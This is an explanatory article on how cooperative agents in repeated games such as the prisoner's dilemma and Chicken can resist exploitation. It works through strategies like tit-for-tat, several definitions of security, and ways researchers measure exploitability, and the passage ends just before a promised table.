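# How a cooperative agent can stay secure against exploitation

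## What can a cooperative agent lose in a repeated game?

In game theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions and receives payoffs, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. An agent cooperates when it takes an action that benefits another player at some loss or risk to itself, in a situation where both players do better if both act that way. The other player exploits the agent if it gains at the agent's expense by not cooperating, compared with what mutual cooperation would have brought. To rule this out completely, the agent has to stop cooperating, and then it loses the gains it could have shared. Game theorists, biologists and researchers who train artificial agents have all worked on how to keep most of those gains while leaving an opponent little to gain from exploitation.

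### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran the first experiment with it in early 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The story about prisoners came later. In the game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the agent's payoff comes first.

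| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a letter. T (temptation) is the 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) is the 3 for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) is the 1 for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) is the 0 for cooperating with a defector. Any numbers with T > R > P > S give a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers studying the repeated game usually also require R to be at least the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

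A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of cooperation research, calls the first motive greed and the second fear. If both players defect for either reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating. If they play only once and care only about their own payoffs, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

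In a repeated game, a player can answer a defection in a later round, which can make cooperation worthwhile. In theory, this fails if both players know which round is the last. They defect in that round because it is the same as a one-shot game. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, except in the last few rounds, real people play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length.

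Theorists usually avoid the last-round problem by assuming that the players don't know which round will be the last. After each round, the game continues with probability δ (delta) and otherwise stops. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. The mathematics is the same if the game goes on forever and a payoff in each round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff one round earlier, so δ also measures patience.

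Suppose the opponent cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns the agent 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more, which means the players can expect at least two rounds. Below 1/2, the threat of retaliation is too weak to deter defection. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Swistak (2025) writes more generally that players who heavily discount the future end up back at the inefficient equilibrium of the one-shot game.

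### Ten rounds against a defector

The table covers seven strategies common in this field. Their rules follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The scores come from arithmetic for ten rounds against a defector, a player that takes the uncooperative action every time. Every strategy except always defect cooperates in round one.

| Strategy | Rule | Its score | Defector's score |
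|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 0 | 50 |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | Repeats the other side's previous move | 9 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other side defects once, then defects for good | 9 | 14 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Cooperates unless the other side has just defected twice in a row | 8 | 18 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Plays tit-for-tat, but still cooperates with probability g after a defection | 9(1 − g) on average | 14 + 36g on average |
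| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperates if both sides made the same move last round, otherwise defects | 5 | 30 |

The top row shows the worst case for a cooperative agent, which earns 0 while its opponent earns 50. Two players who always cooperate earn 30 each, so the agent has lost everything it could have gained from mutual cooperation. In the second row, the agent always defects, and no opponent can push its average payoff below 1 per round. This is its security value, the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. But two such agents earn only 10 each, 20 points less than two cooperators, because neither risks cooperating. David Hume described the same loss in the eighteenth century, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. Neither will help first because neither trusts the other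 to return the favour, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security."

Tit-for-tat, the winner of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s, gives up a single point to the defector, 9 instead of 10, and still earns 30 with a copy of itself. Whether that point is worth paying depends on whom the agent expects to meet. Suppose a share q of strangers play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Over ten rounds an agent playing tit-for-tat earns 30q + 9(1 − q) on average. An agent that always defects earns 14q + 10(1 − q). Tit-for-tat comes out ahead once q passes 1/17, or about 6 percent. Always cooperating, by the same method, needs q above 5/13, or about 38 percent. So most of the danger lies in carrying on after the first betrayal; making the first offer is cheap. (This population is an easy one, of course. Its defectors give themselves away in round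 one, and real exploiters may not.)

The right-hand column shows that the defector earns 14 points against tit-for-tat, less than half of the 30 it would have made by cooperating. Both sides are worse off, and the defector has not exploited anyone in the strict sense, because defecting lowered its own score. It does exploit an unconditional cooperator, against whom it earns 50 points.

Generous tit-for-tat falls somewhere between, depending on g. One published formula for g gives 1/3 at these payoffs, which would mean an average of 6 points for the agent and 26 for the defector. Giving up those points makes sense only if forgiveness has some benefit, which it does when players can defect by accident. A single accidental defection makes two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating, and occasionally cooperating after a defection can end that cycle.

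### Four kinds of opponent

An opponent that always defects is the easiest to deal with, because it does not react to anything the agent does. The agent's best reply is to stop cooperating, and the only uncertainty is how many rounds it needs to notice the defection. An agent can do well against this opponent and still be badly insecure, because other opponents cause losses in other ways.

An opportunist cares only about its own payoff. It looks for a weakness to exploit and cooperates if it finds none. Tit-for-two-tats scores 8 points out of a possible 10 against the plain defector, but an opportunist who has worked out the rule can exploit it by defecting in every odd round and cooperating in every even one. Because the opportunist never defects twice in a row, the agent never retaliates, and after ten rounds the opportunist has 40 points and the agent 15. Against tit-for-tat, the same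 pattern gets the opportunist only 25 points, less than it would have scored by cooperating in every round.

A bully can openly get the same 40 to 15 split. It defects every other round, expects cooperation in all of them, and meets any refusal with permanent defection. The agent averages 1.5 per round if it gives in and 1 if it refuses from the start, so giving in is the better reply in a long game with no known end. Bullying is therefore profitable against an agent that always plays the best reply to whatever strategy it faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a subtler strategy, Extort-2, which cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round's outcome. These probabilities are chosen so that, in the long run, Extort-2's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is twice its co-player's. A co-player that always cooperates averages 2.25 per round against Extort-2,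 which averages 3.5. A co-player that always defects averages 1.

An adversary wants the agent to do badly and will accept a lower score to make that happen. Retaliation works on an opportunist because defecting for ten rounds against tit-for-tat scores 14 instead of 30. An adversary who does the same also ends up with 14, but considers the game a success because the agent has dropped from 30 to 9. Threats and promises about the adversary's own payoff don't work on it, so the agent can only limit its losses.

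Treating everyone as an adversary would be a mistake, though. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the cautious rule of choosing the option with the best worst case makes most sense in zero-sum games, because there the opponent gains by lowering the agent's score. Where both sides can gain together, a rational opponent may be happy to see the agent do well. An agent that plans only for malice will always defect, and it will earn 10 points with partners who were willing to give it 30.

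### Two meanings of "prosocial"

Researchers use "prosocial" to describe either an agent's motivation or its behavior. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses the first sense, defining a prosocial agent as one whose utility is (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times the other player's. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it weighs both payoffs equally, and at 1 it is selfless. In the second sense, an agent is prosocial if it cooperates on condition that others cooperate. Such an agent can be entirely selfish. The tit-for-tat rule, for example, doesn't refer to anyone else's payoff. Mu and colleagues similarly divide research on learning agents into work on motivations and work on strategies for diverse opponents, and they put protection against exploitation in the second group.

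Giving weight to others' payoffs does not by itself protect an agent from exploitation, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose an agent gives weight α to the other side's payoff and 1 − α to its own. If the other side cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to the agent and defecting is worth 5(1 − α). If the other side defects, cooperating is worth 5α and defecting is worth 1. The agent therefore does better by cooperating with a cooperator when α is above 0.4, and with a defector when α is above only 0.2. An agent with α = 0.5 cooperates with both, so over ten rounds a defector gets 50 points and the agent gets none. The agent values that result at 25 and mutual defection at only 10, so it has no reason to start defecting.

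The agent behaves even more strangely at smaller weights. At α = 0.3, it does the opposite of tit-for-tat, defecting on cooperators and cooperating with defectors.

This arithmetic treats each round separately, and an agent that looks ahead might still retaliate. An exploited round yields 5 points in total and a round of mutual cooperation yields 6, so an agent that weights both players' points equally gains if retaliation persuades the other player to cooperate. The incentive is weak, because each round of mutual defection yields 3 points less in total than an exploited round, while success adds only 1 point per round afterwards. If the agent does retaliate, its protection comes from making its cooperation conditional, which a selfish agent could do just as well. If its cooperation is unconditional, the other player can choose each round between 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting,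 and the choice doesn't affect how the agent plays later.

The player who takes the 5 need not be malicious. The philosopher Peter Danielson designed agents as computer programs that could read one another's code before moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of them, a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates if the other program would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. It cooperates with copies of itself and defects against defectors. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate either way, so the reciprocal cooperator defects against it and takes the temptation payoff.

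Concern for others does better in a game with a different order of payoffs. In a typical version of the stag hunt, two hunters who hunt a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Because R (4) is now larger than T (3), nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other hunter will hunt hare.

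Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising α for either player in such a game enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt the stag. In their simulations of two learning agents, making one prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent's own payoff also rose, because a partner who learns that the agent reliably hunts stag does best by hunting stag too. They caution that a higher α may be counterproductive in games that do not fully satisfy the stag hunt's inequalities. The prisoner's dilemma violates the central inequality, so a partner who learns that the agent reliably cooperates there can gain 2 points a round by defecting.

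## When does a cooperative agent count as secure?

Most researchers want an agent in a repeated game to be secure, so that hostile players can't exploit it, and efficient, so that it reaches good joint outcomes with players who are inclined to cooperate. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, trace both goals to Axelrod's work on tit-for-tat and add that they often call for completely different behaviour.

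"Secure" has at least five meanings in this literature. It can mean that the agent's long-run average stays above a floor, that its total loss stays below a limit, that its opponent never ends up ahead, that an opponent gains nothing by exploiting it, or that nobody gains by bullying it out of a fair share. An agent can meet some of these definitions and fail others. Tit-for-two-tats meets the first two but fails the third, since an opponent scored 40 points against it while it scored 15.

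### A floor under the agent's payoff

The simplest floor is the security value, which is the highest payoff the agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. It is found by working out the worst possible payoff for each of the agent's options and taking the highest of these. In the prisoner's dilemma the worst case is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the security value is 1 per round. Crandall and Goodrich consider only fixed actions, but most other researchers let the agent randomise, which can raise the floor. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who sticks to one move can lose every time, while a player who picks at random averages 0 against anyone. Randomising doesn't raise the floor in the prisoner's dilemma, so both calculations give 1.

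Crandall and Goodrich call a learning algorithm secure if, with high probability, its average payoff over an endless game falls no more than a small margin below the security value, whatever the other players do. In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham set much the same requirement, which they call "safety", but they also limit how many rounds the algorithm may take to meet it. That number may grow no faster than polynomially as the margin and the tolerated chance of failure shrink.

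An agent can count as secure even if its total loss grows without limit. For example, an agent might defect in every round except rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it always cooperates. Against a defector, it loses 1 point in each of those rounds, which adds up to 10 points after a thousand rounds and 20 after a million. The loss never stops growing, but the agent's average payoff per round still converges to 1, so it counts as secure.

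ε-safety (epsilon-safety) limits the loss itself. Under the definition in Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, a strategy is ε-safe if its expected payoff never falls more than ε below the security value, whoever the opponent is. They call ε the agent's risk capital, by analogy with money an investor is willing to lose. It matters a lot whether the payoff in this definition belongs to one round or to the whole game. As an allowance per round, an ε of 1 permits everything, because an unconditional cooperator never loses more than 1 per round against the floor. As an allowance for the whole game, an ε of 1 permits a single unanswered betrayal, whether the game lasts ten rounds or ten thousand. On that stricter reading, the agent that cooperates in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 8 isn't ε-safe for any ε, since a long enough game will exceed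 whatever limit one picks.

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, credit the idea of safe strategies to McCracken and Bowling. It has mostly been used in poker and other two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In those games the perfectly safe strategies are exactly the equilibrium strategies, so an agent gives up nothing by being safe unless its opponent plays badly. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) describes a current version, in which the agent starts from a strategy with a certified worst case and may then use only plans whose worst case falls short of that one by no more than a fixed budget. The budget applies even to plans the agent tries in order to learn about its opponent.

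A floor that works in poker may not work for a cooperative agent. Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for full-size poker, so Jeary and Turrini replace the security value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's own starting strategy. That seems reasonable when the starting strategy is already close to equilibrium. It would be useless for an agent that starts as an unconditional cooperator, because that strategy's worst case is 0, the lowest payoff in the game, so no opponent could push the agent below it.

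### How much can tit-for-tat lose?

Tit-for-tat limits how much an opponent can exploit it. If the opponent defects while the agent is cooperating, the agent defects from the next round until the opponent has cooperated once. In the round where the opponent cooperates, the agent is still defecting, so it collects the temptation payoff. It cooperates again, and becomes vulnerable, only in the round after that. Between any two rounds in which only the opponent defects, there is therefore one in which only the agent defects, so the first kind can never outnumber the second by more than one.

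Now compare each round with the security value of 1:

- If the opponent defects on a cooperating agent, the agent loses P − S = 1.
- If the agent defects on a cooperating opponent, the agent gains T − P = 4.
- Mutual cooperation gains the agent 2, and mutual defection gains it nothing.

After each loss of 1, the agent must gain 4 before it can lose again. An opponent therefore does the most damage by taking the first point and then always defecting, as the plain defector did when it held tit-for-tat to 9 points instead of 10. The total loss is at most 1 in a game of any length. This bound requires each gain to be at least as large as the loss before it, T − P ≥ P − S, or equivalently T + S ≥ 2P. Here T + S is 5 and 2P is 2. If the inequality failed, an opponent could alternate between defecting and cooperating, and the agent would lose a little on every cycle. Discounting the future doesn't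 weaken the bound, since every gain comes before the next loss and so is discounted less.

An agent can remove even the last point of risk by opening with a defection and then playing tit-for-tat. It then cooperates only after it has gained 4 points, so its total never drops below the security value. This is a small exception to Roman and colleagues' remark that perfect safety would require always defecting. The strategy is of limited use, though, because two copies of it defect against each other forever.

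When the opponent defects while a tit-for-tat agent cooperates, the opponent goes T − S = 5 points ahead. The scores become level again when the agent defects in reply and the opponent cooperates. The opponent's lead is therefore always 0 or 5, and over a long game the two players' average scores are equal. Tit-for-tat is thus unbeatable, meaning that it never earns less than its co-player over the long run. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call such a strategy a rival, and they also list always defect and grim trigger as rivals.

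Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, extended the result beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In any symmetric game with two players and two actions, an opponent who knows it faces tit-for-tat, and plans as far ahead as it likes, can get ahead by no more than the largest payoff gap possible in one round. This can fail with three actions. In their counterexample, the opponent cycles through actions A, B and C in order, so tit-for-tat is always one step behind and the opponent gains 8 points on it every three rounds, without end. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) links the two results by showing that, in a symmetric two-player game, tit-for-tat is unbeatable exactly when it forces the players' long-run average payoffs to be equal.

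In the prisoner's dilemma, an unbeatable strategy also meets the floor. The two players together get at least 2 points every round, so a player who is never behind must average at least 1. But meeting the floor doesn't make a strategy unbeatable. Tit-for-two-tats can fall at most 2 points below the floor in total, because it retaliates after two straight defections and any later cooperation by the opponent more than makes up the loss. By the standard of ε-safety, it is nearly as good as tit-for-tat. Yet against the opportunist who defects every other round, it stays above the floor but gets only half of what it could have had.

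### Making exploitation unprofitable

A floor on the agent's payoff protects it against all opponents, including those who would hurt themselves to hurt it. Deterrence ensures that an opponent earns no more by exploiting the agent than by cooperating, so it works only against opponents who care about their own payoff.

Grim trigger is the easiest case. The threshold of δ = 1/2 found earlier, for an agent facing permanent retaliation, applies equally to an opponent facing an agent that plays grim trigger. In letters, cooperating pays the opponent at least as well as defecting when

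δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used here, the ratio is 2/4. The numerator is what the opponent gains in the round it defects, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff in that round and its payoff when punished.

Tit-for-tat requires more patience from opponents than grim trigger does. Since it responds only to the last move, an opponent has just three plans worth comparing: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate. Grim trigger's condition is enough to make permanent defection unprofitable. Alternating yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²), against 3/(1 − δ) for cooperating. Cooperating is at least as good only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. The game's expected length must therefore be at least three rounds, compared with two for grim trigger, because an opponent who defects can restore cooperation with tit-for-tat but not with grim trigger.

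An agent can deter exploitation even if it fails all the earlier tests. Generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.1, for example, cooperates after one defection in ten. A permanent defector averages 1.4 points per round against it, while the agent averages 0.9. The agent is below the floor, its total loss grows without limit, and it scores less than its opponent. But the defector earns 1.6 points per round less than it would by cooperating, so an opponent who wants points and can wait for them will cooperate instead.

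The table applies the same arithmetic to the seven strategies from the ten-round comparison, for a long game with no discounting and no mistakes.

| Strategy | Largest total loss against the security value | Can an opponent stay ahead in the long run? | Best average an opponent can get | Exploits an unconditional cooperator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | No limit (1 per round) | Yes | 5 | No |
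| Always defect | 0 | No | 1 | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | No | 3 | No |
| Grim trigger | 1 | No | 3 | No |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2 | Yes | 4 | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 0.1) | No limit (0.1 per round) | Yes | 3 | No |
| Win-stay lose-shift | No limit (0.5 per round) | Yes | 3 | No |

A strategy deters a patient opportunist if the figure in the fourth column is no higher than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. (Always defect meets this condition in an empty way. It offers an opponent nothing to take, and also no reason to cooperate.)

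### Secure and still bullied

So far, tit-for-tat has lost at most one point. It does worse in Chicken, which also shows why a floor alone is a poor defence. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) uses these payoffs, with the agent's first in each cell. The action names are the customary ones.

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
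| Agent yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Agent dares | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

The agent can guarantee itself 0.25 by yielding, so 0.25 is its security value. Suppose the other player commits to daring in every round. The agent then gets 0.25 if it yields and 0 if it dares, so yielding is its best reply. Yielding keeps the agent at its security value, so its loss by the standard of ε-safety is zero. The other player gets 1 per round. If the two had taken turns daring, each would have averaged 0.625.

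Powers and Shoham saw this happen to their own algorithm, which provably met their safety requirement. It did very well overall in a tournament of 200,000-round matches across a large collection of games. But in games like Chicken it always yielded to a strategy designed to bully, which got the better outcome as a result.

We need a benchmark for a fair payoff to say that the yielding agent gets too little. DiGiovanni and Tewari use the egalitarian bargaining solution. A player's gain is its average payoff minus its security value. Of all the pairs of average payoffs that the two players could reach together, the solution is the pair that makes the smaller gain as large as possible. In Chicken, each player gains 0.25 if both yield and 0.375 if they take turns, so the fair value is 0.625 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fair value is 3 each, from mutual cooperation. *Near-Optimal Online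 Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) proposes the same solution as a target for two learning agents because it gives each player at least its security value, and names the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as alternatives.

All three solutions pick the same point in a symmetric game, but in other games the choice among them can matter a great deal. Suppose the other player in the prisoner's dilemma counts its points in units half as large, which doubles all its payoffs. The outcomes themselves are unchanged, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still recommend mutual cooperation. But mutual cooperation now gains the agent 2 and the other player 4, and the egalitarian solution equalizes the gains by having the agent defect on a cooperating partner in a quarter of the rounds. Two honest players with different ideas of fairness could therefore each mistake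 the other for a bully.

Given a fair value for each player, DiGiovanni and Tewari call an agent non-exploitable if its opponent has no incentive to choose an algorithm that holds the agent to its fair value or below. A bully can still try, but it can't get more than its own fair value on average. The formal guarantee covers only opponents who play a fixed strategy with limited memory, as a committed bully does, because it's unclear how to characterise the best reply to an agent that adapts to several kinds of opponent. It also covers only bullies who would get more than their own fair value against the agent's most cautious play. No such bully exists in the prisoner's dilemma, where the most cautious play is permanent defection, so only the plain-language version of the definition applies there.

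A fair outcome also has to be enforceable, which for DiGiovanni and Tewari means that a player who deviates loses more during a limited period of punishment than it gained by deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 by deviating and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so one round only cancels the gain and the agent has to punish for two. Taking turns in Chicken needs no punishment, because a player who dares when it's the other's turn to dare gets 0 instead of 0.25.

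If the other player dares in every round, the agent could keep playing its own half of the turn-taking. The other player then does worse by bullying, averaging 0.5 instead of the 0.625 it would get by taking turns. But the agent averages only 0.125, half of what it could have guaranteed itself by giving in.

Tit-for-tat is harsher on both sides. If an opponent alternates between daring and yielding, tit-for-tat does the same one round later, and both average 0.625. If an opponent always dares, it gets one good round, and then both players get 0 forever. In Chicken, tit-for-tat is therefore unbeatable and non-exploitable, but its loss against the security value has no limit, growing by 0.25 in every round that the stand-off continues. The agent that always gives the best reply avoids such losses, but it gives any opponent who knows its strategy a reason to keep daring. This conflict doesn't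 arise in the prisoner's dilemma because the punishing move there, defection, is also the cautious one, whereas in Chicken the punishing move, daring, risks the worst payoff.

DiGiovanni and Tewari openly accept a weaker security guarantee for their algorithm, LAFF. It leaves out opponents who would earn more than their fair value against cautious play, because such players may be exploiting the agent. Whether that is wise depends on whether opponents respond to how the agent behaves. Punishing opponents who would dare regardless is a waste, but those who choose their strategy after learning how the agent behaves will choose differently if it refuses to yield. Suppose a share p of opponents will dare whatever happens and the rest pick whatever earns them the most. An agent known to yield gets 0.25 from everyone, while one known to hold out for its turn gets 0.125p + 0.625(1 − p) on average,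 which is more than 0.25 as long as p is below three quarters. On these numbers, holding out looks like the better policy unless opponents who always dare are very common, though an agent that meets strangers who know nothing about it can't count on the benefit.

### What the agent owes to others

Always defecting is enough to meet all three standards of security: the agent's average payoff doesn't fall below the security value, it loses nothing relative to that value, and it never falls behind its opponent. But a prosocial agent must also cooperate with partners who are willing to cooperate and avoid exploiting players who cooperate unconditionally, and an agent that always defects does neither.

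Researchers usually test the first condition in self-play, where an agent is paired with a copy of itself. Crandall and Goodrich call an algorithm efficient if two copies settle on an outcome that no alternative would noticeably improve for both. Always defect fails this test because two copies get 1 point each per round when they could get 3 each by cooperating. Powers and Shoham require only that a copy earn at least as much as it would in the worst equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. If this requirement is applied to the equilibria of a single round, it is very weak in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium and an agent can pass with 1 point per round.

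An agent could pass even the stronger test and still exploit others, by cooperating with its own copies and defecting against anyone else who lets it. The usual notion of efficiency doesn't rule this out. The 5–0 split is efficient because any other outcome would leave the exploiter with less. The ban on exploiting unconditional cooperators therefore has to be a separate condition.

Some of the best-defended designs exploit other players on purpose. DiGiovanni and Tewari say that in Chicken their algorithm, LAFF, should learn to dare in every round against a player who gives the best reply to its past behaviour. That player is left with a payoff of 0.25, which makes LAFF the bully by their own measure of fairness. Win-stay lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators by accident. It cooperates with them until it defects once by mistake. Because it defects after any round in which the two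 players' moves differed, it then keeps defecting and takes 5 points a round until another mistake breaks the pattern.

Murase and Baek go further and count the ability to out-earn an unconditional cooperator as a merit of a strategy, which they call "distinguishability". Tit-for-tat lacks it because it equalises payoffs. In an evolving population where everyone cooperates, they argue, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as players who would retaliate, so they can become more common by chance until defectors are able to invade. This is a real argument for exploiting unconditional cooperators, but it concerns a population over many generations. An agent that deals with one partner at a time can forgo the extra 2 points a round from exploitation and still get the full 3 for cooperating.

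## How is exploitability measured?

Researchers can calculate by hand the most that any opponent can take from a rule as simple as tit-for-tat. No one can do this for a neural network or a language model, so researchers have the agent play against chosen opponents and report a score. They mostly use four measures: the agent's loss against a player that always defects, an opponent's gain from its best response to the agent, the gap between the two players' payoffs, and the amount won by a learning program trained to exploit the agent. An agent can look safe on one of these measures and easy to exploit on another.

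### The measure from poker

Researchers have traditionally defined exploitability only for two-player zero-sum games, as *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) points out. In *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on game-playing algorithms, it means how much a player loses on average against a best response, compared with an equilibrium strategy. A best response is whatever earns the opponent the most against this particular player. As a formula,

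exploitability = v* − v(agent, best response),

where v* is the average payoff that an equilibrium strategy guarantees and the other term is what the agent actually gets. In rock-paper-scissors v* is 0, so a player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1 and a player who picks at random has an exploitability of 0.

(Papers differ in how they combine the two players' figures. Some add them, some average them and some take the larger, so the same pair of strategies can have a score twice as high in one paper as in another.)

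The formula works because in a zero-sum game the opponent's best response is also the one that does the most damage to the agent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines the best response as the strategy that minimises the agent's payoff, which in poker is the same as maximising the opponent's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent that earns the most for itself is not the one that harms the agent most. Suppose an opponent plays ten rounds against an agent using tit-for-tat and knows which round is the last. Its best response is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns it 32 points and leaves the agent with 27. The agent's security value over ten rounds is 10. Using that as v* in the formula gives an exploitability of 10 − 27 = −17. This is negative because an opponent maximizing its own score leaves the agent with 17 more points than the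 agent could guarantee itself. The most harmful opponent defects every round. It holds the agent to 9 points but earns only 14 points itself, which is 18 fewer than the best response earns.

A tester therefore has to choose between the most harmful opponent and the most self-interested one, and either choice causes trouble.

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe a problem with adversaries whose only goal is to lower the victim's score. In their example, a small cooperative game, the adversary has an action that gives the victim −1 whatever the victim does. The adversary always picks that action, even though it ruins its own payoff, which they call self-sabotage. The victim learns nothing, since no other choice would have helped it. They prevent this by restricting the adversary to strategies that are a best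 response to something the victim might have played. The remaining attacks expose a weakness the victim can fix. The victim learns to mix its two actions equally, which gets it at least 0.5 on average against any adversary restricted in this way.

The remedy would change little in the prisoner's dilemma. Always defecting is the best response to a player who always defects, so an unconditional defector would count as rational under the remedy, even when it forgoes 18 points against tit-for-tat.

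### The opponent's gain from its best response

The other choice is to keep the self-interested opponent and ask how much it gains. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that makes sense in any game:

e = average over all players of (the most a player could earn by changing only its own strategy − what it earns now).

The score is 0 exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate score 2 per round, because either could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Two players who always defect score 0, the best possible score.

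Exploitability is a poor measure of whether a cooperative agent is secure, because it is calculated for a set of strategies together, and some equilibria are very bad for the agent. In Chicken, for example, a bully that always dares and an agent that always yields have an exploitability of 0 because neither gains by switching alone, yet the bully gets four times as much as the agent. *Student of Games* warns that the guarantees of equilibrium play mean less outside two-player zero-sum games, and Chicken is an example of this.

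The formula is more useful for a single agent if the tester keeps only the opponent's part and compares it with mutual cooperation:

opponent's gain = the most an opponent can earn against the agent − what mutual cooperation would pay it.

Over ten rounds the gain is 50 − 30 = 20 against an unconditional cooperator and 32 − 30 = 2 against tit-for-tat. The 2 points come from defecting in what the opponent knows is the last round, after which no strategy can retaliate. The gain measures deterrence directly, but it leaves out the agent's own payoff, so it doesn't show whether an opponent can lower that payoff without lowering its own.

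### The gap between the payoffs

A third measure subtracts the agent's payoff from the opponent's. It is easy to compute and needs no search for a best response. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports it for simulated agents that give different weights to a partner's payoff. When an agent with a weight of 0.6 met one with a weight of 0, the first cooperated and the second defected. The gap was 5 points per round, the full difference between the temptation payoff and the sucker's payoff. Across the pairings tested, the gap grew roughly steadily with the difference between the two weights.

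Measuring the gap means scoring a different game, which Duersch and colleagues call the relative payoff game. Each player receives its own payoff minus the other's. This game is always zero-sum, even if the original is not, so the formula from poker applies again, with no need to distinguish harmful opponents from self-interested ones. But the relative game does not reward mutual cooperation over mutual defection, since both give a gap of 0. Defecting on a cooperator gives a lead of 5, so the best strategy in the relative game is to defect in every round.

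The gap between the players' scores can therefore be small when a player loses a lot, and large when a player does fairly well. Two defectors finish level, but with 10 points each instead of 30. An unconditional cooperator playing against Extort-2 falls 1.25 points further behind each round but still averages 2.25, more than double its security value. Subtracting one score from the other also assumes that both players' points are worth the same. If the opponent counted in units half as large, a fair 3–3 outcome would appear as a gap of 3.

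### SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses three numbers instead of one to test a learned version of tit-for-tat in games where cooperating takes a long series of moves rather than a single action. S₁(X, Y) and S₂(X, Y) are the average rewards to players 1 and 2 when player 1 uses a policy of type X and player 2 uses a policy of type Y. C is a fully cooperative policy and D is a selfish one. The agent under test, X, is player 1.

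- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

SelfMatch is what the agent earns with a copy of itself. Safety is what the agent earns against a fixed defector minus what another defector would have earned in its place. A defector therefore scores 0, and a more negative score means worse exploitation. IncentC is how much more a partner earns by committing to cooperate with the agent than by committing to defect. If it is negative, the partner earns more by defecting.

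Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat earns 30 points with a copy of itself, so its SelfMatch is 30. It earns 9 against a defector, where a second defector would have earned 10, so its Safety is −1. Its partner earns 30 by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting, so its IncentC is 16. The table gives the same calculation for all seven strategies, using total points over ten rounds with no mistakes. The last two columns show the best response of an opponent that knows the agent's rule and the length of the game.

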